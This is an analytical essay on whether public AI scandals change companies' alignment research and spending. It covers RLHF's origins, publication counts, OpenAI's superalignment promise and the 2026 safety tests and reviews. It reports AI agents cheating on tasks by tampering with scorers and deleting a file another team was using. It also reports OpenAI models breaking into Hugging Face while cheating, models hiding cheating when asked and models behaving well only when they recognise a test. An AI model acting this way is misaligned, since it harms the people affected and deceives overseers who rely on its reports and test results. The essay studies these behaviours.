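Allmendinger and colleagues cite the face audits and a study of American mines as evidence that making failures public can reduce them. Unlike the audits, the mine study measured this effect. In 2010 Congress required companies that file with the US securities regulator to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared those companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file, before and after the change. Injuries fell by about 13% more, and safety citations by about 11% more, at the mines whose owners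 had to file.

The government had already been publishing the same records on a website, so the improvement came from putting known facts in front of investors and managers. Output per worker also fell by nearly 1%, a loss that owners would have had no reason to accept if they were only improving the paperwork.

Data breaches are a less encouraging comparison. Like chatbot scandals, they are sudden, embarrassing and often made public against the company's wishes. Companies rarely publish their security budgets, so there is little direct evidence on whether they spend more on security after a breach. Kwon and Johnson (2014) studied American healthcare organisations and found that security investments made before a breach were associated with fewer later failures than investments made in response to one. Choi and Johnson (2019) found that hospitals spent more on advertising after a breach than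 similar hospitals that had not had one. Advertising, like an apology, may limit the damage from a breach but doesn't prevent another.

Disclosure has also worked less well for cybersecurity than for mines. Allmendinger and colleagues describe research showing that companies that warned investors about hackers were more likely to suffer breaches later, so the warnings were informative. After the regulator issued guidance in 2011, companies began to include such warnings whether or not they were at special risk, and the link weakened. Companies' general warnings about AI may also be growing less informative.

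### When naming could work for other AI failures

The face audits and the mines had three things in common. People could count the harm, as wrong labels or injuries, and someone outside the company did so. The companies also already knew how to reduce it, with more varied photographs or safer working practices. Breaches meet these conditions less well, because a company may not know that someone has broken in, and defences that worked last year may fail against new attacks.

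Some chatbot failures meet all three. For example, a tester can count how often a chatbot gives a suicidal teenager a helpline number, and its maker knows how to train it to do so. Repeatedly publishing rankings of several companies on such a test might achieve what *Gender Shades* did. The testers would have to keep changing the questions, or companies might learn to pass the test without making their chatbots safer. House Oversight Democrats published testimony about face recognition that included a similar warning that narrow standards could turn into "checkbox certification" and let sellers call a product safe without considering how people use it.

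The conditions are much harder to meet for a model that deceives its users. Testers can count only the lies they detect, and a model that behaves well when it recognises a test will get a better score than it deserves. Outsiders who reach a model only through its public service, as the face auditors did, can't see its training or its internal workings. Even with a reliable count, the company might not know how to make the model lie less. Publishing the count would then put pressure on managers to find a remedy, but they could relieve that pressure more quickly by making the model better at passing the test.

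## Where companies' alignment methods came from and what they spend

So far we have started from a public failure and looked for work that followed it, but we can then mistake a method for a response to a scandal merely because it came later. As a check, we can start from the work and ask why people did it. RLHF is the best method to trace because today's chatbots rely on it and its developers wrote down their reasons.

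### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

RLHF began with robots and video games. For many tasks nobody can write a formula that scores success, so Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare short clips of a simulated robot's behaviour. A reward model gave a score to each moment in a clip. If the scores in two clips add up to r₁ and r₂, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with probability

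e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If the scores for two clips of the robot total 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match people's choices, and the robot learns to do whatever scores highly. About an hour of human judgements was enough to teach one robot to do a backflip.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, gives two main reasons for the work. The method could "greatly expand the possible impact" of reinforcement learning by extending it to tasks with vague goals. The researchers also worried, citing writers such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, that AI systems would pursue objectives that differ from human values. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay 15 months earlier after it praised Hitler, but the project, which taught a simulated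 robot to do backflips, seems unlikely to have been a response to that failure.

By 2019 researchers were using RLHF to train language models, at first to continue text in a given style and to write summaries. OpenAI's GPT-3, a much larger language model, followed in 2020. That year other researchers published a set of prompts for measuring how readily language models produce toxic text. Because RLHF came before GPT-3, worry about GPT-3's toxic output can't explain why the method existed, though it could explain why OpenAI applied it to GPT-3.

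Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe that project in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and rank the model's own. Many of the requests being answered came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original with 175 billion. On tasks that required using only the supplied information, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

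InstructGPT improved much less on offensive text. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. Without that instruction, it was about as toxic as GPT-3. When asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions. It did not improve significantly on two tests of bias.

#### Why OpenAI did it

Ouyang and colleagues mention problems that could embarrass a company, including invented facts and toxic or biased text, but they justify the work by its value to users and to later research. They wanted "general and scalable methods that work for future AI systems", and thought they could develop these only by trying them on real products. They also concluded that spending more on alignment was "more cost-effective than training larger models", at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought.

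Scientists have little reason to mention bad press in a paper, even if their managers worry about it, so the omission is weak evidence. The results are stronger evidence, because a team whose main aim was to keep OpenAI out of the newspapers would hardly have accepted a model that was as toxic by default as the old one. The researchers also chose to let InstructGPT carry out harmful requests and left refusals for later versions.

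OpenAI had a commercial reason to adopt the method even without a scandal. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work by a machine doing a million billion calculations a second). Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the extra training used about 1.6% as much computing, though OpenAI also had to pay for contractors and experiments. In the cost model, a company would buy a method this cheap and this popular with customers regardless of how much it expected to lose from a failure.

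OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, with nearly the same method, and ChatGPT did refuse some harmful requests. If fear of embarrassment influenced RLHF at all, it probably did so here, because a company that opens a chatbot to everyone can expect people to provoke it, and a refusal does little for the customer who wanted an answer. But that fear would explain only what OpenAI asked its raters to reward, and not why it used raters in the first place.

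This history supports Christiano's view that companies adopt alignment methods when a product needs them. But he co-wrote both papers, so his view is partly based on his memory of that work.

#### Google's LaMDA and Anthropic's early work

Google's motives were more mixed. In January 2022 its researchers described LaMDA, a language model for conversation. They paid people to rate its answers for quality, safety and accuracy, then trained the model to score its possible answers and discard the unsafe ones. They based their idea of safety on the AI principles that Google had published in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military project. Public embarrassment may therefore have influenced LaMDA's training, but that embarrassment was over a military contract rather than a model's output.

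Google's concern for its reputation had a clearer effect on what it released. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told employees that the company had more reputation to lose than a small start-up and had to be more cautious. Google did not offer LaMDA to the general public until it launched Bard the following year, under competitive pressure from ChatGPT. Holding LaMDA back, like the form that Meta required for access to Llama, limited how many people could see a model's mistakes but did not change the model.

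Anthropic published alignment research before it had a product that could fail publicly. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2017 paper, founded the company in 2021, and it released its first public chatbot in 2023. In a 2021 paper, its researchers proposed using language assistants as a testbed for alignment research and suggested that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. The paper's first author, Amanda Askell, had also written about the economics of product safety.

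Ouyang and colleagues borrowed those three adjectives for InstructGPT, which Askell had worked on before she left OpenAI. The two companies' methods are alike partly because the same people developed them, so the use of a method at both companies isn't independent evidence that commercial pressure produced it. A scandal at one company is also a poor explanation for a method its staff had already taken to the other.

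### What companies publish

RLHF is only one method and might be unusual, but a count of published research covers many more. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, they classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The companies published 383 of these, about 15% of their papers, and the universities published 795, about 12% of theirs.

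Companies increasingly focused their research on aligning and testing models before release. They did less work on bias, and Strauss and colleagues conclude that only academic researchers still give it attention. The gorilla label, the autocomplete suggestions and the errors in face analysis all came from bias, so if embarrassment determined what companies study, bias should have been one of the last subjects they dropped.

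Some of the decline may come from how the researchers found and sorted the papers. Their search terms favoured text models, so they probably missed work on image classifiers, such as Google's tests of the Monk scale. The researchers also observe that companies increasingly treat bias as a part of a model's personality that should be corrected before release. A company that trains a chatbot not to insult Muslims may call this work alignment, so a count of papers about bias might miss it.

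Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for terms related to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and invented facts. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. After adjusting for how many authors came from each institution, they found that universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but six to seven for every company paper on misinformation.

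The companies published about six papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned flattery, persuasion, addictive design or cheating for reward. No paper from either group covered the risk that people might become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them, although families had been suing Character.AI since October 2024. The few months after the first lawsuit left little time to produce a paper, but people had worried about this risk before then.

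The sample ends a month before OpenAI released its flattering version of ChatGPT. Strauss and colleagues count Anthropic's work on flattery among the few notable exceptions to the neglect. Anthropic's researchers had studied the problem before it embarrassed OpenAI, which had no release test for it, so a shortage of research was not the only obstacle.

#### Why papers are a poor measure of effort

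A company can do a lot of work without publishing it. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues cite a report that it may be publishing less for competitive reasons. Companies have a particular reason not to publish research on harm from their own products, because a customer's lawyer could use it against them. In the cost model, publishing such a study raises *v*, the chance of public blame.

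The database also has gaps. It contains an early version of the InstructGPT paper but no citations for it, although the published paper had about 13,000. The paper counts are therefore more reliable than the comparisons of influence.

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps partly on commercial incentives and partly on a philosophy that treats the model itself as the main danger and gives great weight to unlikely catastrophes. They disapprove of this philosophy, but their explanation fits the history of RLHF, in which researchers brought a set of concerns to the companies and the companies' products determined which concerns received the most money.

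Delaney and colleagues had earlier mapped technical safety research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They covered only work on models before release, and Strauss and colleagues found broadly the same shift in emphasis. The mapping also considered which research companies had a reason to do. It identified three subjects that they had barely studied and seemed unlikely to take up unprompted:

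- models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, so that they can study the misbehaviour
- the safety of several AI systems acting together
- systems whose basic design makes them safe

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had to take the safety of systems acting together more seriously, because its models had adopted goals from one another. This is some evidence that a serious failure can draw a company's attention to a subject it would otherwise neglect.

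### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI made the most specific commitment to alignment research of any of these companies. It created a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. OpenAI said it was acting because such systems could disempower humanity or even cause its extinction, and embarrassment over public failures had little to do with the commitment. Bing Chat, which used OpenAI's technology, had threatened people five months earlier, but most of the bad publicity went to Microsoft.

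The promise was smaller than it may sound because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had secured 100 units by then and 1,000 by 2027, the promised 20 units would be only 2% of the total.

OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply into the rest of its research. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to 20%.

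Breaking the promise itself embarrassed OpenAI, and the eight states that sued the company in October 2026 cite the broken promise. Between making the promise and closing the team, OpenAI became far more famous and had far more to lose from a failure. That it closed the team anyway suggests that public exposure doesn't reliably increase spending on alignment.

#### The reorganisations of 2026

In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had closed another team and moved its seven members elsewhere. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the moves to TechCrunch.

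OpenAI's mission alignment team may not have done alignment research, despite its name. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, described it as working to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. Another version of the same TechCrunch article, quoted on Ftrain, described its job as explaining OpenAI's mission to the public and to employees. Platformer reported that OpenAI created the team to promote its mission, which is closer to the second description. If the second description is right, disbanding the team did little to reduce OpenAI's alignment work.

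Two larger changes came in July, around the time of the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on 11 July that OpenAI's safety teams would now answer to a vice president in charge of both research and safety. It was the second such change in less than two years. OpenAI did not connect its models to the breach until 20 July, so the reorganization was not a response to the scandal.

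The second change is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied this and said the leaders of its work on hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and self-improving AI all reported to its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that both sides describe much the same arrangement. Nobody seems to have lost a job. They disagree about whether specialists spread across several teams still make up one team.

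A company can reorganise its safety staff without cutting safety work. Putting safety and research under one manager might bring more of OpenAI's research into its release process, where that research was missing before the flattering update. It might also make it harder for safety specialists to object to a launch, as at Microsoft.

### Figures for 2026

Outsiders could settle some of these arguments if companies published how many people and how much money and computing power they devote to alignment. None of the companies discussed here seems to have a public series of such figures covering the time before and after a well-known failure.

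The most precise recent figure is OpenAI's 20% estimate for the computing power used for monitoring. This estimate is unrelated to its 2023 promise and doesn't cover alignment research.

Companies have also given up time. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents that summer. This is a substantial sacrifice for companies in a race, and its link to the failures is unusually direct. But a delay of a few weeks is little evidence of what a company spends in an ordinary year.

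Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, which gave it a reason to publish more about its finances. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion, still holds $131 billion, and has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. These totals cover the whole business, so doubling or halving a $1 billion alignment budget would not visibly change them.

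Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. Investors may want to hear that safety is cheap, while the public wants to hear after a scandal that a company is sparing no expense. A company's general statements about its commitment are therefore weaker evidence of what it spends than a budget would be.

### Cheating rates

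Another approach is to ignore spending and look at how the models behave. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models on 17 safety tests, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the software that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

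Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's average over 25 scenarios. The results below for the Claude models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok come from a report by InternetUA (2026).

| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
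| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July while trying to cheat on a test. The company then worked on reducing cheating, and by December its models cheated least. We can't tell whether embarrassment over the breach led to this, because the table has no results for OpenAI's earlier models on the same scenarios. Their cheating rate may have fallen after the breach or already been low.

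Google's results are a reason to be wary of explaining the differences by company. Its best model in the table cheated in 8.0% of runs and its worst in 62.8%, a wider gap than the one between OpenAI's best model and Grok. Google's reputation and history of scandals were the same for all three of its models, so something about the individual models, such as their size, age or training, must matter a great deal.

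Grok's best-known failures involved antisemitic posts and sexualised images. xAI could have fixed both completely without affecting how often an agent tampers with a scorer, so Grok's score doesn't show that scandals fail to improve models, either.

#### What a low rate can hide

If a model rarely cheats, the reason may be that it finds the tasks easy. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a machine-learning conference paper, found that models which almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. It explains this by proposing that training suppresses cheating only while the model can find an honest solution. If so, making a model more capable will reduce how often it cheats on a fixed set of tasks, even if the company does no extra alignment work.

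The same study found that simple changes to the test environment reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or about 88%, without making the agents worse at their tasks. That implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Such changes can't explain Gray Swan's ranking if every model faced the same scenarios. But the result means a company could greatly reduce cheating in its own products with a patch that closes loopholes in the software around the model.

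Companies might also train their models to do well on safety tests. Gray Swan makes this harder by keeping its test questions private. But Cotra warns that when companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

Leading models did much worse in a British government test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that all five models tested had cheated on hacking tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. The test used earlier models and a different kind of task, so it doesn't contradict Gray Swan's results. But it shows how much a model's apparent honesty can depend on the task.

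### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A rating of low risk is as hard to interpret as a low rate of cheating. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the danger its models posed as of 15 July. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

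Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, which they attributed mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

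The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but removed nothing. Some examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies partly on the models' limits. It first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It then argues that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the company's checks, a claim METR found less convincing.

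An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model can cause a disaster only if it is able to, is inclined to, and gets past the safeguards. If the chances of these are 1%, 20% and 50%, the overall risk is 0.1%. If a new model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a disaster and the other two chances stay the same, the risk rises to 5%. The first model looked safe mainly because it was unlikely to be able to cause a disaster, and alignment work had contributed little to its safety.

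For the same reason, a low rating can't show whether past failures made a company more careful. Anthropic could have learned a lot from other companies' scandals and still have a higher rating in August than in February, because its models had become more capable. It could also have learned nothing and gotten a low rating because its models were too weak to do much damage.

METR had much more access to private data for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which covered the danger from AI systems that do AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If they had, the limits on their abilities might not keep the risk low for much longer.
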